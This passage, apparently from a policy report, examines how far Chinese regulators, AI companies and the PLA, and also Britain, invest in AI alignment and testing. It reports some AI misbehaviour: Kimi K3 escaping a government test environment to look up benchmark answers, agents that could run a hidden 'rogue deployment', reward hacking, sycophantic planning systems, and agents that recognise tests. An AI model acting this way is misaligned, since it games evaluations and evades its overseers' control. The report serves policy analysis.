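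CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including Yu's CAICT, so the government did not have to create an agency or give one the power to delay a product. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. But the network also gives influence to people who seem sincerely worried about catastrophe, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

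By July 2026 the situation had improved somewhat. Triolo saw a growing division of labour, in which Shanghai AI Laboratory built tools for testing advanced models and institutes in Beijing worked out which dangers to test for. The laboratory trains large models itself, so its staff know how to examine one from the inside. Its director described a single process for testing what models and agents can do, how safely they do it and how they use tools.

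But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory had legal authority to demand a company's model before release, or that a bad result would automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds models that compete with those it might evaluate. Drell's panel objected to a similar conflict of interest in American nuclear weapons reviews, but those reviewers had access to the weapons they were reviewing.

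Chip shortages add to the problem. Several people in Shanghai told Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the Asia Society report, that American export controls make Chinese AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power skimp on testing. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and in the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, more expensive computing power sometimes improves safety. Still, a laboratory that has to choose between a training run and a month of tests has more reason to skip the tests than one with chips to spare.

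### What companies must do by law

China already requires companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before they offer the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The rules, which took effect in August 2023, also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity, and require AI to uphold "core socialist values".

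A technical standard that TC260 issued in 2024 sets tests that a company's model must pass. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of the ones it ought to answer. This last limit helps keep political control from making chatbots commercially useless, since a chatbot could avoid all political harm by refusing every question.

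These reviews have delayed products. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had visited one company's office to test its model, that the model failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process took months. Of the kinds of evidence in the table, this one involves the greatest sacrifice, but the reviews mainly concern political content.

The review holds up only the public service in China, and the company can keep training its next model in the meantime, which limits how much the delay sets the company back.

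The same standard advises providers to be wary of AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but includes no test for these abilities. The 2023 rules also don't cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Under those rules, a ministry could therefore retrain a model for its own staff, or a company could use a powerful unreleased model for its own research, without a review.

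In October 2025 China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. Under the article, the state supports AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and will improve ethical rules and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks. The article gives developers no specific duty, so a company can't break it by releasing a deceptive model, though a regulator could cite it when writing stricter rules.

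China may pass more AI laws. A Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. In November the economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). There is reason for some caution about this promise, because the State Council included a draft AI law in its annual plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. Life-cycle standards could still help with alignment, because they could apply during training, before a model reaches the public, and whenever someone retrains it.

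None of these binding rules requires a company to show that its model will stay under its operators' control. Only nonbinding guidance addresses loss of control directly, and the rules that can delay a product are mostly about content.

### From political control to alignment

One can read this record hopefully. Even during a race with the United States, the Chinese state has made some of its most valued companies wait months for permission to launch, build test banks, and train their models to refuse some requests. The Party could add tests for deception or resistance to shutdown to this existing process without creating a new institution. It also has a strong motive to do so, since it won't tolerate disobedient chatbots and should be even less willing to tolerate disobedient agents.

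Some of the evidence from 2026 supports this reading. Xi has spoken publicly about human control, TC260 has described the relevant behaviour precisely, and Shanghai has people who can test for it. The government also seems prepared to make companies give up income for other strategic reasons. Graylin cites reports from July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, although sales abroad had become Chinese laboratories' main source of growth.

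The less hopeful reading is that the state puts resources into political control because it wants that control, and has no comparable wish for alignment. People close to China's regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found loss of control largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Developers did what the rules required and already found them burdensome. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

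Regional officials also have career reasons to skimp on alignment. According to Graylin, the Party judges regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Suppose a mayor learns that a local company's agent sometimes exceeds its instructions. Delaying the agent by three months would hurt the mayor's record on jobs, growth, and innovation without visibly improving stability. The mayor would act at once if the same company's chatbot insulted the Party, because that would threaten stability. An AI accident that frightened the public could give the mayor a reason to delay flawed agents, but only after the accident had happened.

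The two kinds of control also need different tests. A content review checks answers anyone can read, and it tolerates some failures. Suppose an agent does something seriously disobedient in one task out of 1,000. There is about a 37% chance that a test of 1,000 tasks would include no disobedience, and if it included one case, the agent would still meet a 90% pass mark. An agent that recognised the test might score even better. To check alignment, the regulator would have to look inside the model or watch it at work for long periods, which requires far more access than a list of questions.

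Part of the skill would carry over, because a company that trains a chatbot to avoid banned subjects learns how to make a model follow rules even when users try to trick it. In the narrow sense of direct alignment, the model is doing what the state wants. But the training rewards only acceptable answers, so the model may still have learned the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did.

The evidence so far suggests that the Chinese state could act as the hopeful reading expects, but that its actions have been closer to the other reading. There is reason to expect some progress, because TC260's frameworks are becoming more precise and guidance often comes before binding rules in China. A requirement to report how often a frontier model deceives its evaluators would be a much better sign than another speech.

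Such a requirement need not be very expensive. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models. One team spending two weeks on each model would need about 38 years to test them all, but only 40 weeks to test the 20 most capable. A bigger drawback would be delaying the companies on which China's hopes of catching up depend. Until the state is willing to impose that delay, the company that builds a Chinese frontier model will mostly decide how thoroughly it is tested for misalignment.

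## Have Chinese AI companies paid for safety?

Chinese law leaves companies largely free to decide how much to spend on preventing loss of control. Since 2024 many have promised to spend something. Outsiders have found little evidence that they kept those promises, but in October 2026 one developer, Moonshot, gave up a measurable amount of capability to make its model less dangerous.

### Four rounds of promises

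Chinese developers have joined four rounds of voluntary commitments, public safety promises that no law enforces.

| Date | Signers | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Seoul | 16 companies from around the world, of which only Zhipu (now Z.ai) was Chinese | Set red lines for severe dangers, and plan what to do if a model reaches one |
| December 2024 | 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent | Attack their own models to find severe threats, disclose what models can and cannot do, set up safety teams, protect data, and take precautions with open-source models |
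| July 2025, Shanghai | A group of Chinese companies without DeepSeek | Repeat the December promises, with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation |
| February 2026 | 13 Chinese companies | Make AI agents safe |

Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) found that the December promises share much of their language with the Seoul ones, but they put far less weight on red lines. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show it would not overregulate AI. Putting less weight on them makes the promises cheaper to keep, because a company that sets a red line may have to hold back a finished product in addition to paying for tests.

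The state was involved from the start. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides, led the December round, and the ministry's research institute, CAICT, announced it. Singer points out that an earlier alliance pledge, from 2019 and 2020, became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies therefore had reasons to sign besides safety, since signing could please a ministry that might later turn the promises into law.

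AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek gave no such support to the July 2025 round and calls its absence conspicuous. The alliance's latest round concerns agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the companies signed it in early February 2026, before most of that spring's official warnings about the agent OpenClaw.

### Did the companies keep them?

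In 2025 AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled the Seoul promises, and that compliance elsewhere was uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies more closely. Seven outside reviewers judged nine companies on the same 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. An overall score of 4 is an A, and anything much below 1 is a D- or an F.

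| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Of the three, Z.ai most clearly broke a promise, because it had signed a commitment at Seoul to publish one. But the French company Mistral also signed at Seoul, and the reviewers told it to publish a full framework too. The American company xAI, another Seoul signer, did publish a framework, but the reviewers found that it did not connect dangerous test results to decisions about releasing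 the model.

A company's nationality explains only part of its grade. The five American-owned companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7, a gap of about one point, but Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two points apart.

Of the grades, those for risk assessment best show whether companies have put resources into safety, because they cover tests that companies have carried out, not tests they have promised. All three Chinese companies failed. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four highest-scoring American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also gave METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including unreleased ones, and to private information about how staff used them. The companies risked an embarrassing result by granting this access, and METR concluded that AI agents inside them plausibly had the ability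 and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

Some of the Chinese companies may have done more than their grades suggest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers relied mainly on public evidence and a survey, which neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered. A company that tests a model thoroughly but tells nobody therefore gets a poor grade. The reviewers still credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai with some safety research and some protection against dangers from its internal use of AI.

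Four Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some now say that whether they would pause depends on what their competitors do. Pausing could have cost them more than anything else in their frameworks. The changes narrow the gap between what Western and Chinese companies might pay for safety in a crisis, but not the gap in what they spend on tests now.

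Little is known about how many people Chinese companies employ on safety or how much they spend on it. A few newer signs of effort came too late for the index. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in September 2026 that Z.ai had released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department. It also covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing "reward hacking", in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its developers score its work. This is alignment work in the strict sense, but DeepSeek would have a reason to do it even if it cared nothing about losing control of AI, because an agent that cheats on its tasks is also a poor product.

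### What Chinese evaluators have found

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published a document of this kind. The framework uses red lines to mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings that a model is getting close to one. The laboratory and Concordia also tested Chinese and foreign models for misuse risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for deception, self-replication, secret cooperation between AI systems, and AI research that escapes human control.

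Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on strategic deception, so AI Frontiers considers the tests a significant step. The laboratory ran them with software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the tests showed Chinese evaluators converging with British and American ones. The framework doesn't bind any company, but it could influence future standards because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, has chaired a new AI safety working group at the standards committee TC260 since March 2026.

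CAICT, which announced the December 2024 promises, also tests models. In February 2026 it added deception and loss of control to its benchmark. Concordia found that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list of risks, and the first results, on agents that run on phones and similar devices, dealt mainly with harmful content and unsafe tasks. Many of the agents did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

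A company risks little from a bad result in CAICT's tests. In July 2025 the institute released tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that it reports most results without naming the model. Customers therefore could not use the results to choose the safest model. CAICT's priorities may partly explain why it withholds the names. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the institute ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks the danger is unlikely to arise soon.

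Concordia does name models in its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform tracks four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, it produces a risk index from how capable a model is and how safely it behaves. A model is most worrying when it is very capable and has weak safeguards.

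Such an index can rise while safety stays the same. For example, if it multiplied a model's capability score by the share of safety tests the model failed, a model that scored 40 and failed 30% of its tests would have an index of 12. A successor that scored 80 and still failed 30% would have an index of 24. A developer therefore has to improve safety every time it improves capability to keep the risk the same.

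The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest risk index for loss of control had risen 50% in a year, more than in any other area. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, Concordia's summary, reports that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. The risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, but the summary doesn't report a similar fall in loss of control.

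Concordia judges the danger of losing control partly by measuring honesty, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. These scores are indirect evidence of the danger at best, since an honest model could still pursue the wrong goal.

In May 2026, Concordia's report on the first quarter of the year found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia's platform covers developers in several countries, so the finding isn't only about China. It suggests that companies have been investing in the kind of safety that is easier to measure and sell. A developer can count how many dangerous requests its model refuses, and customers and regulators can check the count, but fewer people ask whether an agent would resist a shutdown.

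Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July, and by August it had reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version's methods could explain some of the increase, but much of it is probably real, because hacking skills also improved greatly in those months.

### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, change and run on their own computers. Before the release, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do.

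The company measured the effect with its own test of how well a model exploits real software flaws, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

The cut doubled the share of hacking tasks that Kimi K3.1 Pro could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%. It also put the model behind a Chinese open-weight rival that the uncut version would have beaten, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7%. But Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model still solves more than twice as many hacking tasks as Kimi K3, so the public faces a more capable hacking tool than before.

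Kimi K3's low score is also a poor measure of caution. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that American and British government evaluators found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for its weak hacking. An American official has alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's models. If so, it would have had few examples of advanced hacking to learn from, because Anthropic blocks such requests.

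Moonshot probably lost little money, because the model remained excellent at the ordinary programming that most customers pay for. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test for coding agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Those who lose out are mainly people who use hacking skills for defence. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models had proved less useful, The Straits Times reports. Chinese developers use such cases to promote open-weight models, and a company that removes hacking skills from its model weakens that argument for its own product.

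Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check the figures until the company published the model's weights. Publishing them lets anyone test the 81% version, but the 90.5% version is still private, so outsiders can't confirm the size of the sacrifice, which depends on both.

Removing hacking material from the training data should last longer as a safeguard than training the model to refuse. People who download a model can often strip out its refusals, but to teach it a missing skill they would have to find hacking material and train the model on it. The developer also can't correct a mistake later. *Experts examine AI's potential risks* (Xu, 2026) cites a warning in the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

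Moonshot was under pressure when it made the cuts. In July, the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a British government test environment and looked up the answers to a benchmark online. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also connects the decision to growing fears about AI hacking. According to July reports cited by Graylin and colleagues, Beijing was also considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. This gave Moonshot, which wanted to keep publishing its models, another reason to look responsible. Moonshot still gave something up for safety, but a decision made under pressure is weaker evidence of what it would do if the pressure stopped.

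The escape also shows why this was not a sacrifice for alignment. Kimi K3's testers wanted it to solve problems, but it went looking for the answers instead. A successor that knows less about hacking may find it harder to escape, but removing that knowledge does not make it less inclined to cheat. Moonshot made its model less useful to criminals, but the announcement's hacking figures don't show whether the model is more obedient to its operators.

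### Why have they paid so little?

The companies mostly do the safety work that regulators check, as Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly thought that the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. They described leaving the most extreme dangers entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". If these accounts are right, the companies will spend more on preventing loss of control soon after the state requires it, and probably not much before.

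Chinese laboratories also blame the shortage of computing power. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones. Frontier developers therefore train largely on foreign chips that they access through partners abroad. Their engineers also spend time adapting models to Chinese hardware, which leaves them less time for safety tests.

But a shortage of chips can't explain why a company has no safety framework, because writing one takes a few capable people and almost no computing power. The reviewers also told Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to set up whistleblower policies, which require even less. And xAI received an F although American export controls don't keep it from buying chips.

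Releasing a model's weights limits which safety measures a company can usefully spend money on. OpenAI can monitor its models because they run on computers it controls. A developer that releases the weights can't monitor or switch off copies on other people's servers, so it has to do its safety work before release. It also earns nothing when another company hosts the model, which leaves less money for that work. Chinese developers are unlikely to stop releasing weights for safety's sake. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes the practice as a deliberate response to China's lack of computing power that also gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for.

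Releasing weights doesn't by itself make a developer careless. In Concordia's 2025 data, open-weight and closed models were about equally safe overall, but open-weight models did notably worse in biology. Moonshot made its cuts because it was about to release the model's weights.

Competition is probably a stronger reason. In several models of AI races, those who are behind take more risks. The index fits that pattern outside China too, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead in both capability and safety, while xAI and Mistral trail in both. Money could also explain the pattern, because the leaders can afford larger safety teams. Moonshot's timing fits either explanation, since it gave up some capability when its model nearly matched the best American ones at coding.

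### What the companies reveal about the state

The Chinese state has many ways to influence these companies. It owns part of DeepSeek, and investors expect it to support the company's long-term success, according to Graylin. Central and local governments are also seeking shares in start-ups. If senior officials asked for tests for loss of control, few companies would refuse, so the companies' neglect of these tests is some evidence that no senior official has asked.

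The fact that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks is fairly weak evidence that the Chinese state would not pay for alignment. Officials may have asked for safety work in private, or may be waiting until they have reliable tests. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the state would pay, and that a willing state would have had a 40% chance of making its leading companies publish frameworks by now, compared with 10% for an unwilling one. The lack of published frameworks should lower the observer's estimate only to 40%.

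The state's treatment of the companies is stronger evidence, because officials chose it. The industry ministry's institute announced the December 2024 promises and has the expertise to check them, yet it usually withholds the names of the models it tests. No company is publicly known to have suffered for breaking a promise about frontier risks, though officials have delayed products over political content.

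None of this shows how the state would behave if it owned an advanced AI system. A ministry that tolerates a carelessly built chatbot might insist on a carefully built system for its own communications, because it would suffer directly if that system stopped following instructions. Or it might adapt a commercial model, as American agencies do, and then have to pay for any alignment work the company had skipped, which could be a lot for a Chinese model.

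Nobody outside China knows of a frontier model that the Chinese state runs itself. Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest, since it trains large models with government support. It has published more on deception and self-replication than the index's reviewers could find from Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. This suggests that Chinese researchers with state backing will study loss of control when their jobs don't depend on winning customers. The laboratory's work has so far required the state to pay for researchers and computing time, but applying its red lines to DeepSeek could require the state to delay a national champion.

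## How do the Chinese military and other national programs weigh speed against control?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is seeking tools based on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, so it must either do any alignment work those companies skipped or go without it. Its procurement records suggest it is in a hurry, although writers in its official newspaper insist that people must make the final decisions.

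### What the PLA wants to buy

Chinese leaders divide military modernisation into three stages: first machinery, then networks and data, and now "intelligentization", which adds AI. In this kind of warfare, AI would analyse huge amounts of data so that commanders could decide faster and strike more precisely. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted systems that could forecast political unrest, help officers plan operations, detect American ships and submarines, and control more than 80 aircraft at once.

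Most of the projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Three months of alignment tests, as in the convoy planner example, would double the length of a three-month project. Skipping the tests on a prototype may not be careless if the PLA tests the finished system before fielding it, but the requests don't show whether it does. The requests also leave out classified projects, and a request does not prove that anyone delivered the product. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether companies had built everything they described.

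According to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement documents for tools based on these models over about six months that year. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also reports requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek.

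Some developers plan to change the models considerably. In a patent application from December 2024, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on reports from spies, intercepted signals and satellite images. A model changed this much would need new alignment tests even if its original developer had been careful.

Contractors are also offering AI agents to the PLA. In March 2026, while officials were warning about the agent OpenClaw, the PLA supplier DataExa launched a military version called MilClaw, according to *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*.

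### What Chinese officers write about control

PLA researchers have written openly about AI's faults, mostly its unreliability. Haver cites researchers at the Academy of Military Science who warned in 2023 that generative AI could make intelligence work on defence technology dangerously uncontrollable. Others judged language models unsuitable for direct use in analysing public information because the models invent facts.

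A 2026 article in the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, described a problem closer to misalignment. The South China Morning Post reports that the article warned of sycophancy, in which a model learns from human feedback to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic planning system would endorse whatever attack its commander already favoured, even though the PLA wanted it to inform the commander.

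In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a *PLA Daily* article, Rong and Hu (2025) asked whether people could control an AI that surpassed them. They wrote that AI must be "aligned" to human values and remain under human control. Both work at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They also recognised that an army that won't let AI fire weapons loses much of AI's power to deter an enemy. The article had no visible sequel, and its translator found that PLA writing then turned to practical subjects such as deploying DeepSeek's models.

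*PLA Daily* belongs to the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces, and prints nothing without authorisation. Its articles show what the PLA is willing to say in public, which may differ from what officers believe. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of them. The number describing human commanders as having final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But the newspaper also printed far more articles about AI, so their share of AI coverage rose only from about 5% to 6%. Lim's keyword search measures how often writers repeat an idea, not how seriously they mean it.

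The reasons writers give for keeping humans in charge of decisions can be poor guides to alignment. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports that a December 2024 article argued AI could not replace human decision-makers because it lacked self-awareness. But an AI system can pursue the wrong goal without being self-aware.

Chinese officials repeatedly tell foreign audiences that military AI must be kept under control. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants people to be able to suspend weapons at any time. An arms control white paper from November 2025, summarised by Concordia AI, calls for quality control and ways to respond to risks. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman said that weapons must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway" (China Daily, 2026). He was criticising the Pentagon's demand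 for unrestricted use of AI, so China gave up nothing by saying this.

Keeping these promises would take more work. To be sure that officers could stop a weapon at any time, the PLA would have to test whether the stop command still worked when the enemy jammed the radio link, and whether the AI ever acted to avoid being stopped. Outsiders know almost nothing about whether the PLA runs such tests, or whether its testers can keep a faulty system out of service.

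### Does the Party's grip on the army slow delegation?

The PLA answers to the Communist Party, whose leaders want to decide when it fights, so they might be especially slow to hand decisions to machines. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* offers some support for this, since PLA researchers list political risk among the obstacles to AI command, along with bias, unreliability and a lack of trustworthy data.

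But the Party also distrusts its officers, which can push it toward AI. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Xi Jinping has since removed some of its most experienced commanders. By August 2026 only two of the Central Military Commission's seven members remained, Xi and a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops. Lim suggests that Xi may be betting on AI to repair some of the damage.

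*PLA Daily* offers almost no support for the idea that the Party's demand for control is what holds AI back. Its writers say that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war, and they defend commanders in military terms over 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because officers can use military language to protect their own standing and the newspaper can't criticise Xi's purges.

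The Party's wish for control probably slows the formal transfer of authority to AI while encouraging commanders to rely on AI advice. If the commanders are inexperienced, relying on that advice may differ little in practice from handing over authority. For example, if an AI planner produced ten bad plans, a veteran might approve two and a novice seven, even though both had full authority to reject them all.

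The purges could also corrupt the data used to train AI. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may exaggerate how ready their units are. New military disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Suppose 90 of 100 brigades report that they are ready for war when only 60 are. A model trained on those reports will estimate about 90, and it will look accurate if testers check it against the same reports. The PLA could discover the fault only by inspecting the brigades. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that look for submarines, are less exposed.

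Lim found no *PLA Daily* article that connects false reporting under political pressure with military AI. The PLA's experts may see the danger but be unable to publish their concerns. Even so, a military will find it harder to fund a remedy for a fault it can't discuss openly.

### Britain's two budgets

Britain funds alignment research directly. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to help ensure that powerful AI systems "reliably act as we intend them to". It offers researchers up to £1 million each. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that £5.6 million of this came from OpenAI, and that Microsoft and others also gave support.

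The institute's own budget is larger. The British science and technology department planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Only part of this money is for alignment, because the institute also studies misuse and measures what models can do.

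The Ministry of Defence has its own plans for AI, which it set out in *The Defence Investment Plan* in June 2026.

| British spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million, including outside money | From 2025 |
| AI Security Institute, planned budget | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| AI Security Institute, extra funding | £120 million | Announced October 2026 |
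| Four military AI programmes | £300 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |

The institute may therefore receive more funding than the four military programmes combined. But the Digital Targeting Web, a network that uses AI to help connect sensors, commanders and weapons, will receive about 67 times as much as the Alignment Project's first round.

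The ministry's reasoning resembles Hegseth's. It wrote that "whoever gets new technology into warfighters' hands most quickly will win", and gave Taskforce RAID, one of the four programmes, £100 million to deliver AI in bursts of six to nine months. It wants "a high degree of assurance" in the taskforce's intelligence tools, but assurance is not the main purpose of any of the four programmes. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that recent reforms have sped up British procurement but have not necessarily addressed how AI differs from other purchases.

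The UK's rules on military AI are stricter than its spending suggests. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is binding on every defence project that includes AI and requires meaningful human control, but the ministry calls the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state". A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply later, which appears to let it continue its project in the meantime. Officials knew that full compliance would be expensive. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* record that "Responsible AI is not free" and that the ministry must budget for training and technical assurance.

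Britain's grants to universities are good evidence that a state will fund alignment research, but much weaker evidence that it would accept the alignment tax, because a grant does not delay a British weapon. Britain also has an unusual reason to fund research that everyone can use. It relies on AI from other countries, so it benefits when an American company can align its models more easily.

### States that are behind

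CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* examined 59 articles that Chinese defence experts published between 2020 and 2022. The experts saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, and many worried that the PLA was still behind. In some models of AI races, a competitor in this position, hostile and behind but with a realistic chance of winning, takes the most risk. Rong and Hu similarly predict that gaps in technology will probably lead countries to deploy immature AI weapons.

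The three countries' records don't consistently show that countries behind in AI are less careful. The United States leads, yet Hegseth told its forces that "speed wins". Britain is well behind and funds alignment research, but it is a poor test because the United States is its ally and it has little to fear from losing the AI race.

Being behind can also make it easier for a state to be careful in some ways. If it adapts a free model instead of training one, it can spend some of the time it saves on testing. It can also learn from the leader's accidents. The Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted a rise in PLA commentary on America's wartime use of AI. The PLA may be looking for mistakes to avoid, or for methods to copy as quickly as possible.

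### How war changes the choice

Suppose an AI air defence system would save five lives a day in a war. Alignment tests would take 30 days and have a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise kill 1,000 people, so they would save an expected 100 lives. A country at peace should run the tests because it loses no lives by waiting, but a country at war would lose 150 and should field the system at once. If engineers can shorten the tests to 15 days, the country at war would lose only 75 lives by waiting, so it should test first. Peacetime work on faster tests could therefore make a wartime military more careful.

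War also raises enmity. Ukraine is fighting an invasion, so it might consider defeat almost as bad as any accident with its own AI. Its enmity would then be above two-thirds, the level at which the two states no longer both took care in the earlier example where a careless state always won. Russia could lose the war and survive as a state, so it has less reason to gamble, though its leaders may fear what defeat would mean for them.

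There is little public evidence of how China or Russia weighs speed against alignment. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the two countries were "moving very fast" on AI. This is weak evidence, because he speaks for a rival government and a fast program can still test its systems. Even proof that one of them rushed untested drones to the front would be weak evidence of how it would treat more powerful AI, because a faulty drone can kill the wrong people but can't take over a command network.

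The war in Ukraine has also affected countries that are not fighting it. British planners describe Ukraine's battlefield adaptation as "fast, lethal and relentless", and want a new drone taskforce to field equipment in "weeks not years". Britain could need that speed if a war began suddenly. Until then, it is adopting a wartime schedule without facing the harm that delay causes in wartime, which was the best reason for skipping tests.

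### The declaration on military AI

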